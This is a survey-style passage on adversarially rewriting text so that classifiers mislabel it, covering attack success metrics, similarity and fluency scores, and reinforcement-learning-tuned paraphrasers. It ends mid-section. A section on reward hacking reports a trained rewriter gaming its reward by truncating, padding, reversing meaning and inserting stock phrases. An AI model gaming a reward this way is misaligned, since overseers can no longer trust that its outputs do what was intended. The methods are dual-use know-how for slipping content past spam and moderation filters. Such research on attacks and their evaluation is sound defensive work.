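# Adversarial rewriting of text by prompted language models: attack success, fluency and readability

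## What an adversarial rewrite is and how it is scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or true or false news story. Companies use classifiers to filter messages, moderate comments and flag misinformation. An adversarial rewrite is a reworded text that keeps the original's meaning and true label but that the classifier labels incorrectly. The classifier under attack is called the victim. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through, and a researcher might do the same to find out how easily the filter fails.

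Early attack programs mostly replaced single words, whereas language models can reword whole sentences. An attacker can prompt an existing model to write misleading paraphrases or train a model further to produce them. Comparing the two methods requires a definition of success, and researchers have used quite different ones.

### The attack as a formal problem

Take a text x with true label y, and a victim f that labels it correctly, so that f(x) = y. The attacker wants a rewrite x' such that

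f(x') ≠ y

while x' still meets certain conditions on meaning and language. Without those conditions the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace a glowing review with a scathing one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote the condition as a single inequality, Sim(x, x') ≥ ε, where Sim is a function that scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept.

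That inequality is a proxy for three requirements that Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) set out in *R&R*: a person should find x' fluent, find it similar in meaning to x, and still give it the label y. Having people judge thousands of candidate sentences is impractical, so Xu and colleagues computed scores for fluency and similarity, and assumed that x' keeps the label y if it is similar in meaning to x.

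A rewrite that keeps a text's meaning usually keeps its correct label too. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample. If the task is to sort passages into modern and early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports a more ordinary case, in which many of the rewrites that language models produced of hateful and toxic messages were less aggressive than the originals. If a rewrite removes the insult, a victim model that labels it harmless is correct, and the attack has not succeeded.

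Morris and colleagues sort the possible conditions on an adversarial rewrite into four kinds: meaning, grammar, overlap in spelling, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Not every attacker needs to meet all four. For example, people who download a pirated document know that somebody altered it to get past a filter, and they don't mind.

### What the attacker learns from the victim

In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit texts to the victim and see the output, but has no access to its parameters or gradients. Under score feedback, the victim returns its confidence as a number, such as 0.93 for "positive". Under label-only feedback, it returns just "positive". (Much of the literature calls these the soft-label and hard-label settings.) If a change lowers the confidence from 0.93 to 0.71, the attacker can see that progress only under score feedback, because the label is still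 "positive".

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA* that most commercial interfaces return no scores, which makes the label-only setting more realistic. They also set a query budget, which limits how many times the attacker may query the victim for one text. Queries cost money, and a stream of nearly identical inputs may reveal the attack. With a budget of η, the task is to find the highest-quality x' such that f(x') ≠ f(x), using at most η queries.

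An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without its query budget, the number of times it may query the model under attack. Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler, a 2019 attack by Jin and colleagues, on short film reviews against BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often turn into a classifier. TextFooler succeeded on 13.69% of the reviews with 50 queries per review, 51.87% with 100, and 73.24% with 150.

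The label-only attacks in the same experiment reached a 90.66% success rate with only 50 queries because they start by swapping words at random until the label flips. They then use the remaining queries to restore original words and find better substitutes. With few queries, the success rate therefore stays high but the text is more damaged. One older label-only attack, HLA, altered 30.95% of the words at 50 queries and 24.14% at 150.

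### Swapping words, and what it does to grammar

TextFooler is a word-substitution attack that relies on score feedback. It first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the victim's confidence in the correct label drops. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those with a different part of speech and those that push the similarity of the whole sentence below the threshold, and tries the rest on the victim. If any of them flips the label, it keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word. Against BERT on film reviews, this cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words changed and an average of 166 queries per text.

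The procedure changes one word and leaves its neighbours as they were, so even a good synonym can fit the sentence badly, for example by not agreeing in number, person or tense. Jin and colleagues report failures of their own attack, such as "A man with headphones is motorcycle", where it had replaced "biking". Morris and colleagues ran an automatic grammar checker over 3,115 altered texts from TextFooler and one similar attack. It found "a" before a plural word, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. Checking that the replacement is the same part of speech doesn't catch every error. One rewrite by the LBA attack praises a restaurant's service as "top buttocks", having replaced the noun "notch" with another noun.

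An attack can try to steer away from such damage by scoring each candidate for quality. Guo and colleagues do this in LBA with a weighted sum of four terms:

Q = λ1·S + λ2·C + λ3·G + λ4·P

Here S is the similarity in meaning between the candidate and the original. C rewards a candidate for changing fewer words than the attack's first successful version did. G is 0 if the candidate adds grammatical errors to the current version and 1 if it does not. P concerns perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, on which lower is supposed to mean more fluent. The first two weights thus favour closeness to the original and the last two favour fluency. Guo and colleagues tried several settings on film reviews with BERT as the victim and 100 queries per text:

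| Weighting | Words changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All four equal | 14.23% | 228.41 |
| Tilted towards similarity | 13.67% | 251.83 |
| Tilted towards fluency | 15.52% | 189.26 |
| Setting finally chosen | 12.41% | 207.07 |

Moving from the fluency tilt to the similarity tilt keeps more of the original words but raises perplexity by about a third. An attacker who insists on few changes may therefore end up with odder phrasing, presumably because one strange word can have the same effect as several ordinary ones. This trade-off doesn't always hold, since the chosen setting does better than the similarity tilt on both measures. The published details also contain two apparent errors. The similarity row lists a weight of 0.40 for all four terms, although the weights should add up to 1. The printed formula for P rises with perplexity, which would reward worse text, but the low perplexity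 under the fluency tilt suggests that the program rewarded lower perplexity.

### Prompted and fine-tuned rewriters

Given any text, a language model computes how probable each possible next word is, and it writes by choosing among the probable ones. Its parameters, which are numbers set during training, determine those probabilities.

A prompted attacker gives a language model written instructions without changing its parameters. For example, the attacker might tell the model to reword a review so that it stays favourable but a classifier would label it unfavourable. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds a handful of worked examples, such as three reviews each paired with a rewrite that a classifier mislabelled. The examples influence the output only while they are in the prompt.

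Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters so that it tends to produce misleading rewrites even without examples in the prompt. In the simplest version, a trainer collects pairs of originals and successful rewrites and trains the model to assign those rewrites a higher probability. In another version, the model produces rewrites, the victim model labels them, and training makes the ones the victim misclassified more likely.

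Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used both prompting and fine-tuning to get models to write about a given topic, a harmless task that illustrates the difference in effort. Prompting took one extra line of text, while fine-tuning took 400 example sentences per topic and 30 training steps on a small set of added parameters.

Comparisons that count only queries per text omit the queries used to train a fine-tuned rewriter. Such a rewriter may have queried the victim model many thousands of times during training and then need only one query for each new text. A prompted attacker with no such training can use only the information it gets from the queries allowed for each text.

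### Measuring success and meaning

The attack success rate is

(texts for which the attacker finds a misclassified version) ÷ (texts the victim classified correctly before the attack)

The denominator excludes texts that the victim already got wrong, since those don't need to be attacked. Some papers report only the victim's accuracy before and after the attack, in which case the success rate is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. For TextFooler on film reviews, this is (86.0 − 11.5) ÷ 86.0, or 86.6%. The plain rate doesn't measure whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning, so researchers mostly use one of two similarity scores to check that.

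The first is cosine similarity between embeddings. An encoder H, itself a trained model, turns each text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cos(x, x') = H(x)·H(x') ÷ (‖H(x)‖ × ‖H(x')‖)

Vectors that point in the same direction score 1. The second measure, BERTScore, compares tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT gives each token a vector that depends on its context. Each token in the original is matched to the most similar token in the rewrite, and the average of these highest similarities is the recall R. Matching from the rewrite back to the original gives the precision P. The final score is F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

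BERTScore and cosine similarity both rate sentences with opposite meanings as similar. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence that calls a project a complete success, exceeding all expectations, with one that calls it a complete failure, falling short of them. BERTScore was 0.9644 and cosine similarity was 0.8191. Almost every word in one sentence has a counterpart in the other, and words like "success" and "failure" appear in similar contexts. They then compared a spam text with a version rewritten as a polite note about billing, which kept the phone number. BERTScore was 0.8285 and cosine similarity was 0.2871. A cosine threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept the sentence with the opposite meaning and reject the rewrite that still works as spam.

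One could argue that the spam rewrite deserves to fail, because it mentions a monthly subscription that the original does not. A spammer wouldn't care about that but a strict reader would, and no threshold can resolve their disagreement. *SPARTA* (2025) also notes that the cutoffs researchers use depend on the encoder, so the same threshold does not set the same standard everywhere.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use a stricter test. They count a rewrite as equivalent only if it and the original entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. They attack models that answer questions from supplied documents, but the test also works for attacks on classifiers. It rejects the success and failure pair, and it rejects the billing note because nothing in the original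 implies a subscription. A language model has to judge each pair, which takes a lot of computation when an attack generates thousands of candidates per text. For such attacks, Sharma and colleagues guide the search by cosine similarity and apply the entailment test to the finished rewrites.

Language models also make mistakes as judges. In Sultana and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o correctly gave the opposite sentences a similarity of 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, but Llama-3-70B gave high scores to rewrites that contained only fragments of the original.

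### Fluency and readability

Perplexity is the usual stand-in for fluency. For a text of T words,

PPL = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(word t | all the words before it) )

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each word. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words at each step. The value depends on the model that does the computing, and some papers report the logarithm instead, so figures from different papers rarely line up.

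Perplexity doesn't take the original text into account, and *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) warns that a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning. Perplexity is also not a very good measure of fluency. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, showed that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, that repeating a phrase lowers it, and that punctuation can change it a lot. Macocco and colleagues compared perplexity with a large language model's fluency ratings, which agreed reasonably well with their own, and found a rank correlation of zero. Text that looped ("If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot") had low perplexity, while the ornate, original sentences that fine-tuned models wrote had high perplexity. The number of different words divided by the total number of words, a much cruder measure, had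 a correlation of 0.81 with the ratings.

That zero probably overstates the problem for adversarial rewrites, because many of the texts behind it came from methods that interfere with a model's internal activity and often make it repeat itself. Paraphrases of film reviews seldom have that fault. The point about ornate prose is harder to dismiss, because if fine-tuning gives a rewriter a richer style than prompting does, that style will worsen its perplexity score. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes a correction that squares a measure of how varied a text's word pairs are and divides the result by the logarithm of the perplexity, so that a text cannot gain by being monotonous.

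Fluency comparisons are also subject to a selection effect, because attacks may succeed on different texts. On a set of hateful posts, Xu and colleagues found that TextFooler's successful rewrites looked more fluent, with lower perplexity, than those of their own attack, R&R, largely because TextFooler had succeeded on posts that were more predictable to begin with. The original posts had an average log perplexity of 3.24 for TextFooler's successes and 3.94 for R&R's.

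Readability is a different property, and its best-known formula involves no language model at all. Flesch Reading Ease is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Ordinary prose falls between 0 and 100, and anything below 30 is heavy going. Two invented sentences show how far apart fluency and readability can be:

- "This agreement shall be governed by and construed in accordance with the applicable laws of the relevant jurisdiction, notwithstanding any provision to the contrary."
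- "This film are good and I likes it a lot."

The first example is legal boilerplate, which should have low perplexity under a language model trained on thousands of contracts. It has 24 words and 46 syllables, and scores about 20 on Flesch Reading Ease. The second has ten words of one syllable each and scores about 112, which is above the usual scale, but a language model would assign a low probability to sequences like "film are" and "I likes". Flesch Reading Ease ignores grammar, meaning and word order, so shuffling the ten words would not change the score. A rewriter that breaks long sentences into short ones will raise the score even if the result is bad.

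### One attacker, several success rates

Suppose an attacker targets 100 texts that the victim labels correctly. For 80 of them, it finds a rewrite that changes the victim's label, but only 50 of those rewrites keep the original meaning and true label. The success rate is 80% if every changed label counts and 50% if only valid rewrites count. The share of label changes that are valid, 62.5%, is easily confused with these two rates. Some experiments instead combine success and closeness to the original in a single figure, such as the BODEGA score.

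Something similar happens with real data. At 50 queries per text, the LBA attack of Guo and colleagues flipped BERT's label on 90.66% of short film reviews. When GPT-4o labelled the rewrites, it gave 66.20% of them the true label. Multiplying the two gives a label-preserving success rate of about 60%. Part of the drop is due to GPT-4o's own errors, since it labelled only 91.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly. On film reviews about ten times as long, the same calculation lowers the success rate only from 87.31% to about 80%, perhaps because a few odd words do less harm in a 200-word review than in a 20-word one.

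Most researchers set a similarity threshold instead of checking the meaning of each text, and their choice of threshold changes the result. Suppose that of the 80 flips in the invented example, 72 have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, 44 reach 0.90 and 15 reach 0.95. The attacker's success rate is then 72%, 44% or 15% for the same 80 rewrites, depending on the threshold. The 44 that pass at 0.90 may not all be among the 50 that kept their meaning, because a rewrite that reverses the original meaning can still have a high similarity score.

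TextFooler's success rate depends heavily on how similar a rewrite must be to the original text. Against BERT on short film reviews, the attack succeeded 86.6% of the time with its original settings. Xu and colleagues accepted only rewrites with a similarity above 0.95 and recorded 26.0%. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search procedure but added a grammar check and raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for sentences, levels at which human readers tended to agree that the meaning had survived. Success fell to 10.6%, and on longer film reviews it fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. The three groups trained their own BERT classifiers, which accounts for some of the spread but is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. Nearly all of the fall came from the similarity thresholds. On the short reviews, removing the grammar check raised success only to 11.6%, while removing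 the threshold on swapped words raised it to 52.9%.

When the threshold is applied during the search rather than afterwards, the attacker can try again after a rejection, so a higher threshold does not automatically lower the success rate. Sultana and colleagues used a language model as the judge and raised its minimum passing score from 5 to 7 out of 10. With Llama-3-70B as both attacker and victim, success on spam messages dropped from 62.9% to 40.63%. With GPT-4o in both roles, it rose slightly, from 48.48% to 51.51%, which they attributed to variation between runs.

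Loose rules can make the weaker of two attacks look stronger. Jin and colleagues reported higher success for TextFooler than earlier work had reported for a genetic algorithm, which recombines candidate rewrites over many rounds. When Morris and colleagues ran both search procedures under identical constraints, the genetic algorithm had the higher success rate, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's lenient rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from accepting looser synonyms. But the genetic algorithm needed far more queries, about 3,226 per text against 77 under the lenient rules, so TextFooler might well do better on a budget of 100 queries.

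## A paraphrase model fine-tuned to fool a classifier

A paraphrase model restates a sentence in other words. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues fine-tuned one so that its paraphrases misled a sentiment classifier. This was an early example of a fine-tuned rewriter. They had outlined the method in *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022).

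They started with Parrot, a freely available paraphraser built on T5, a 2020 language model that turns one text into another. They trained it with reinforcement learning because ordinary fine-tuning would have required thousands of rewrites that already fool the victim. A formula gives each rewrite a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring rewrites more probable. The attack needs score feedback, meaning that the victim has to report its confidence.

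### What earns a reward

Write f(x)_y for the victim's confidence in the true label y. The rewrite x' lowers that confidence by

V = f(x)_y − f(x')_y

and the reward is

r(x, x') = max(0, min(10, 35 × δ × V))

where δ is 1 if the rewrite meets every constraint and 0 if it fails any of them. If a rewrite lowers the victim's confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 and meets the constraints, it earns 35 × 0.15 = 5.25. A rewrite that raises the confidence earns 0.

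The reward formula doesn't include the victim's final label. The reward reaches its cap of 10 once the victim's confidence in the correct label has dropped by about 0.29, so a rewrite that lowers a two-way classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.66 earns the maximum reward even though the classifier is still right. Rewarding partial progress lets the model learn from its early attempts, few of which change a label.

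The constraints behind δ are:

| Requirement | How the program checks it | Passing value |
|---|---|---|
| Same true label | Probability, from a model trained to spot contradictions, that the rewrite contradicts the original | Below 0.2 |
| Same meaning | Cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings | At least 0.8 |
| Acceptable English | Probability, from a classifier of linguistic acceptability, that the sentence is acceptable | At least 0.5 |
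| Similar length | Difference in characters | At most 30 |
| No added contrast phrase | Whether the rewrite starts or ends with a phrase like "however" or "nonetheless" when the original doesn't | None added |

The first check is needed because cosine similarity can be high even for sentences with opposite meanings. It is weaker than requiring each text to entail the other, because a rewrite can leave out half of the original without contradicting it. Roth and colleagues added the last two constraints by trial and error after seeing what the model wrote without them.

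A single failure cancels the whole reward, so the model can't make up for lost meaning by fooling the victim more thoroughly. But a similarity of 0.81 earns as much as 0.99, so the reward doesn't encourage similarity beyond the threshold.

### The baseline and the KL penalty

Training uses an adjusted reward,

R = r(x, x') − b(x) − 0.4 × D_KL

and minimises the loss

−R × log π(x' | x)

where π(x' | x) is the probability that the model, in its current state, gives to the rewrite x'. If R is positive, minimising the loss makes that rewrite more probable. If R is negative, the rewrite becomes less probable.

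The baseline b(x) is the average reward of the model's most recent batch of 48 rewrites of the same text. A reward of 5 is below average for a text where almost any rewording fools the victim classifier, but excellent for one where most rewrites get a reward of zero. Subtracting the baseline compares each rewrite with other rewrites of the same text, which makes learning faster and less erratic.

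D_KL is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the model's rewrites, of

(1/T) × [log π(x' | x) − log ρ(x' | x)]

where T is the number of tokens in the rewrite and ρ is the original paraphraser, which stays unchanged throughout. If the tuned model comes to favour sentences that the original paraphraser would hardly ever write, the difference grows and R falls.

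Suppose the rewrite that earned 5.25 has a baseline of 3 and a D_KL of 1.5. Then R = 5.25 − 3 − 0.6 = 1.65, so training makes the rewrite more likely. If it had been 31 characters too long, r would be 0 and R would be −3.6, so training would make it less likely.

The KL penalty partly measures fluency. The term −(1/T) × log ρ(x' | x) is the rewrite's log perplexity under the original paraphraser, so odd phrasing increases the penalty. The other term increases it when the tuned model puts most of its probability on a few rewrites. With rewards of up to 10 and a penalty weight of 0.4, both effects are small early in training. Later, when nearly every rewrite of a text earns 10, the baseline is also close to 10, so the KL penalty makes up most of R.

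### Success before and after tuning

Roth and colleagues attacked two sentiment classifiers, both small models related to BERT. One labels extracts from film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative. The other labels sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news, as positive, neutral or negative from an investor's point of view. All the texts had at most 32 tokens. The test sets were small, with 359 reviews and 159 news sentences.

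For each test text the model wrote 48 rewrites, and the attack succeeded if the classifier mislabelled at least one that met all the constraints. The rewrites can be generated by sampling or beam search. Sampling picks each token at random, favouring likelier ones. Beam search keeps the 48 most probable unfinished sentences at every step and returns the 48 most probable finished ones, which tend to be near-duplicates. Two variants of beam search divide the 48 into groups and penalise each group for repeating the others' choices. The low-diversity variant has six groups and the high-diversity variant has 48.

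The table gives the success rates. Roth and colleagues tuned the model with either less or more randomness in the rewrites it produced during training:

| Texts and model | Sampling | Beam search | Low-diversity beam search | High-diversity beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, untuned | 30.6% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 24.5% |
| Reviews, tuned with less randomness | 41.8% | 85.5% | 43.2% | 66.0% |
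| Reviews, tuned with more randomness | 46.8% | 85.5% | 57.7% | 37.3% |
| Finance, untuned | 20.8% | 11.3% | 13.2% | 21.4% |
| Finance, tuned with less randomness | 72.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 76.1% |
| Finance, tuned with more randomness | 83.6% | 88.1% | 79.9% | 77.4% |

The untuned model is a plain-paraphrase control, and it fools the victim classifier on 11% to 31% of texts when allowed 48 attempts per text. Beam search gives the lowest attack success with the untuned model but the highest with the tuned one. Before training, the most probable paraphrases are close copies of the original, so the victim labels them correctly. Training makes misleading rewrites more probable, and beam search then finds them.

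One sentence in the 2024 paper gives the best beam-search success rates as 61.9% and 82.0%, but its tables and its comparison of query counts give 85.5% and 88.1%. The tables are more likely to be right, because 85.5% is 307 of the 359 reviews and 88.1% is 140 of the 159 news sentences, while no whole number of texts gives 61.9% or 82.0%. Those two figures might be averages over several runs or left over from an earlier draft.

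Each tuned result in the table comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by performance on separate validation texts. The runs differed a lot, so averages would certainly be lower, and a single run might do much worse. The figures are still a fair estimate of what the method can do, because an attacker can also train three times and keep the best model. Training took between 4 and 64 hours on one graphics card.

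### Fewer queries per text, many more in training

Roth and colleagues also ran nine word-level attacks on the same texts under the same constraints. These included TextFooler; BAE-R, which takes candidate replacement words from a language model; and IGA, which uses a genetic algorithm. The strongest attack could insert and delete words as well as replace them.

| Attack | Reviews, success | Reviews, queries per text | Finance, success | Finance, queries per text |
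|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| BAE-R | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
| IGA | 86.9% | 512 | 76.1% | 860 |
| Strongest word-level attack | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Tuned paraphraser | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

With about 50 queries per review, the tuned paraphraser beats TextFooler by 18 points. The strongest word-level attack succeeds 8 points more often than the paraphraser but uses 20 times as many queries. The paraphraser submits all 48 rewrites every time, but an attacker who stopped at the first success would usually need only a few queries, because on average 19.6 of the rewrites succeed on reviews and 27.6 on financial news. When submitting the rewrites, the attacker needs only the victim classifier's labels, not its scores, because the rewrites are already written.

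The table leaves out the queries used in training. In every pass through the 2,972 training reviews, the model wrote one rewrite of each for learning, then 48 more of each to update the baselines. It also wrote 48 rewrites of each of the 367 validation reviews. If every rewrite went to the victim, that comes to about 163,000 queries per pass, and training could run for up to 100 passes. The tuned model saves 928 queries per review compared with the strongest word-level attack, so it would have to attack about 176 reviews to make up for one pass, and about 17,600 to make up for 100. For Roth and colleagues, the extra queries took only computing time, since they had downloaded the victims. They would matter much more to an attacker facing a paid interface that logs its traffic.

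The tuned model's advantage over word-level attacks was smaller in a third experiment, on the TREC dataset, where the victim sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a number or a place. Against BERT, the tuned model succeeded on 95.8% of questions, averaged over three runs, and the untuned paraphraser succeeded on 42.2%. BAE-R reached 88.5% with about 32 queries, and the strongest word-level attack reached 91.2% with about 150.

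Roth and colleagues present a few of these rewrites as closer in meaning to the originals than the word-level versions. One of them turns "Where does one find Rider College?" into "How does one find Rider College?" The victim model sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, so changing the question from a place to a method changes its true label. The model's prediction, that the question asks for an abbreviation, is wrong for both versions. But the rewrite passed all five constraints even though its true label had changed.

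### How often the true label survives

To find out how common such cases are, Roth and colleagues had three annotators judge whether rewrites of 41 sentences from the Financial PhraseBank kept the original sentiment. The majority judged the sentiment unchanged in 59% of the tuned model's rewrites, 50% of those from the strongest word-level attack, and all of those from the untuned paraphraser. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, but didn't know which method had produced each rewrite.

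The 2022 outline stated that people preferred the tuned model's rewrites to those of word-level attacks, but these figures only weakly support that claim. With 41 originals and one word-level rewrite of each, the standard error of the 50% figure alone is about 8 points, nearly as large as the gap between the two attacks.

Multiplying the attack success rate by the label survival rate gives a rough rate of valid success. For the tuned model, 88.1% × 0.59 is about 52%. The same calculation gives about 46% for the strongest word-level attack and 11% for the untuned paraphraser with beam search. Tuning therefore increases valid success by a factor of about five, compared with about eight for raw success.

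These products are rough, partly because the annotators saw rewrites from low-diversity beam search, whereas the 88.1% comes from ordinary beam search. Using the low-diversity variant's success rate of about 80% gives 47%. The 41 sentences were also all ones that both the tuned model and the word-level attack had attacked successfully, and the untuned paraphraser's perfect score comes from only 18 of them, presumably the easiest.

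Another difficulty is that 59% is a share of rewrites, while 88.1% is a share of texts. If 27 rewrites of a sentence fool the victim, at least one may well be valid even when most are not. An attacker who can recognise the valid ones might therefore do better than 52%, while one who picks at random should expect about 52%.

The published examples suggest how rewriting can change the correct label. The dataset labels "the company will reduce a maximum of ten jobs" as negative. The tuned model rewrote this in one version as "the company will also see success in reducing a maximum of 10 jobs". An investor could reasonably read that as good news, in which case the victim classifier's changed prediction would be correct. The contradiction check has little basis for rejecting the rewrite, because the company cuts up to ten jobs in both sentences.

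### Reward hacking

During training the model also found ways to earn rewards that had little to do with paraphrasing. Researchers call this reward hacking: the model raises the number that the formula produces without doing what the formula was meant to encourage. Roth and colleagues illustrate it with a review of the film *Safe Conduct*, which, "however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The behaviours they saw included:

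- **Truncation.** The sentence stops after "well-intentioned", so only the praise is left.
- **Padding.** The whole sentence stays and "and and and and and and" follows it.
- **Contradiction.** The words "fails to" disappear and the film hits the bull's-eye.
- **Foreign material.** A phone number, a few words of French or an odd Unicode character turns up in the sentence.

They banned very short outputs and the addition of contrast phrases, and relied on the existing checks to catch the other behaviours. The length limit rules out this truncation, which removes 43 characters. It allows the padding, which adds only 24 characters, so the acceptability classifier has to catch it.

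The final models still used stock phrases. For a review complaining of "unlikable characters", all eight rewrites listed from beam search with the tuned model ended in "but there is something" or a clipped version of it. The constraints forbade endings like "nonetheless", but the tuned model learned a similar ending that they didn't cover. Roth and colleagues note that the model learned which phrases shift the victim classifier's prediction on many texts and inserted them widely. The count of 19.6 successes per review is therefore less impressive, since many of them may be small variations on one trick. The attack would also be fairly easy to block once a defender had noticed the phrase.

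"But there is something" is an unfinished thought that a human editor would cut. An acceptability classifier may do well on sentences that people wrote without trying to fool it, but a model trained against it keeps producing candidates until it finds sentences the classifier wrongly accepts. Perplexity would be no safer as a reward, since repeating a phrase lowers it. For the same reason, a fluency measure used in the reward can't also serve as independent evidence that the rewrites are fluent. Roth and colleagues argue that an imperfect measure can still be useful if its exploits are limited. Here, 59% of the rewrites kept their true labels, which suggests that the exploits were limited but not rare.

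They compared the perplexity of the tuned models' outputs under the four generation methods and found three roughly equal and high-diversity beam search worst. They did not report perplexity for the untuned paraphraser or the word-level attacks, so these measurements don't show how much fluency was lost. In the examples they read, they judged the tuned model to be sometimes visibly worse at paraphrasing than the original.

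In a master's thesis on the same kind of attack, *Fast, fluent, fooling. Teaching machines to mislead text classifiers*, Maciąg (2024) also found that trained rewriters settle into a narrow range of paraphrases. Maciąg adds that if the meaning check is poor, the attack can degenerate into style transfer, which changes a text's tone but keeps its subject. The sentence about success in cutting jobs fits that description well.

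### Adding the goals together

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a rewriter with a different reward. Their method, TPRL, starts from FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They first taught it to paraphrase with about 77,000 sentence pairs, chosen so that the two halves shared few words but kept a similar meaning. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

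r = 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × MI

where p is the victim's confidence in the true label after the rewrite. MI, for mutual implication, is the average of two probabilities from an entailment model: that the original implies the rewrite, and that the rewrite implies the original. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 again holds the model close to its starting point.

Mutual implication gives a low score to opposites, but the reward adds the two goals together, so a high score on one can pay for a low score on the other. Maciąg proposes combining reward terms with a weighted harmonic mean, which is low whenever any of its terms is low. Three invented rewrites show the difference, for a text on which the victim's original confidence was 0.95:

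| Rewrite | p | MI | Roth and colleagues | Kassem and Saad | Harmonic mean of 1 − p and MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Reversed meaning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Good adversarial paraphrase | 0.40 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

(The first reward assumes that the paraphrase meets all the constraints and that the reversal fails the contradiction check.) All three formulas rank the good paraphrase first. The sum separates it least from the two useless rewrites, and truncation can score even higher than those rewrites. A shortened text that the original implies, but that doesn't imply the original, has an MI of about 0.5. If it also reduces p to 0.05, it scores 0.73 under the sum, almost as much as the good paraphrase. Kassem and Saad list using a single number for two goals as a limitation. In one case, with BERT and a set of hateful posts,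 training collapsed and the model never learned to attack.

The TPRL study mainly aimed to improve classifiers by training them on the rewrites, so it reports the victims' accuracy on rewritten texts instead of a success rate. The five victims' accuracy was 35–42% on TPRL's rewrites and 63–90% on paraphrases from the same model before reinforcement learning. The comparison is somewhat loose because the untuned paraphrases failed the study's filter for mutual implication on three of the five datasets. Retraining the classifiers on TPRL's rewrites raised their accuracy only to 42–49%. Maciąg, by contrast, reports that retraining eliminated the weaknesses the attacker had found.

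TPRL's published examples reword more freely than a word-substitution attack could. A line recommending a film to people who enjoy "thoughtful comedies with interesting conflicted characters" becomes "this is a good comedy for those who like thoughtful comedies with interesting characters". The rewrite changes the sentence structure but keeps the recommendation, and the only detail it drops is "conflicted". Another rewrite introduces an error by describing William Shatner "in a pompous professor", where the original had "as".

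The study's two fluency measures give conflicting results for reinforcement learning. Perplexity got worse for three of the five victim classifiers, with the largest rise from 254 to 493, and improved for the other two, though for one of them by only about a point. A classifier of grammatical acceptability rated TPRL's rewrites higher than the untuned paraphrases for all five, at 86% to 87% against 73% to 86%. Kassem and Saad had removed all punctuation from their texts, which makes perplexity unreliable here. During training, they used a fluency-scoring tool to choose the best of ten candidates before computing the reward, and this selection may also have contributed to the higher acceptability ratings.

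People judged that 72% of TPRL's rewrites of film reviews kept the original sentiment, compared with 51.5% and 32.2% for two earlier sentence-level attacks, but the TPRL sample had only 36 rewrites. The difference between TPRL's 72% and the 59% for the tuned paraphraser of Roth and colleagues may not be due to mutual implication, because the texts, annotators and victim models all differed. Sentiment in a film review is also easier to recognise than the likely effect of a news sentence on a share price.

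### RL-ATTACK drops the paraphraser

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept reinforcement learning in *RL-ATTACK* but went back to replacing words. Their attacker is a BERT model, which can suggest a token for any position in a text. They trained only the parameters that turn BERT's internal representation of a position into a list of suggested tokens, about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million.

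During training, the program picks positions at random, substitutes the attacker's suggestions and rewards the attacker for lowering the victim's confidence. In an attack, the program first deletes each token in turn to find the three that most affect the victim's output, much as TextFooler does. It then tries up to 40 suggestions at each of those positions, keeping the ones that lower the victim's confidence most, until the label changes or the queries run out. The attack therefore needs the victim's scores every time it runs, whereas a tuned paraphraser needs them only in training.

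The reward formula has room for meaning:

r = α × (drop in confidence) + (1 − α) × (similarity in meaning)

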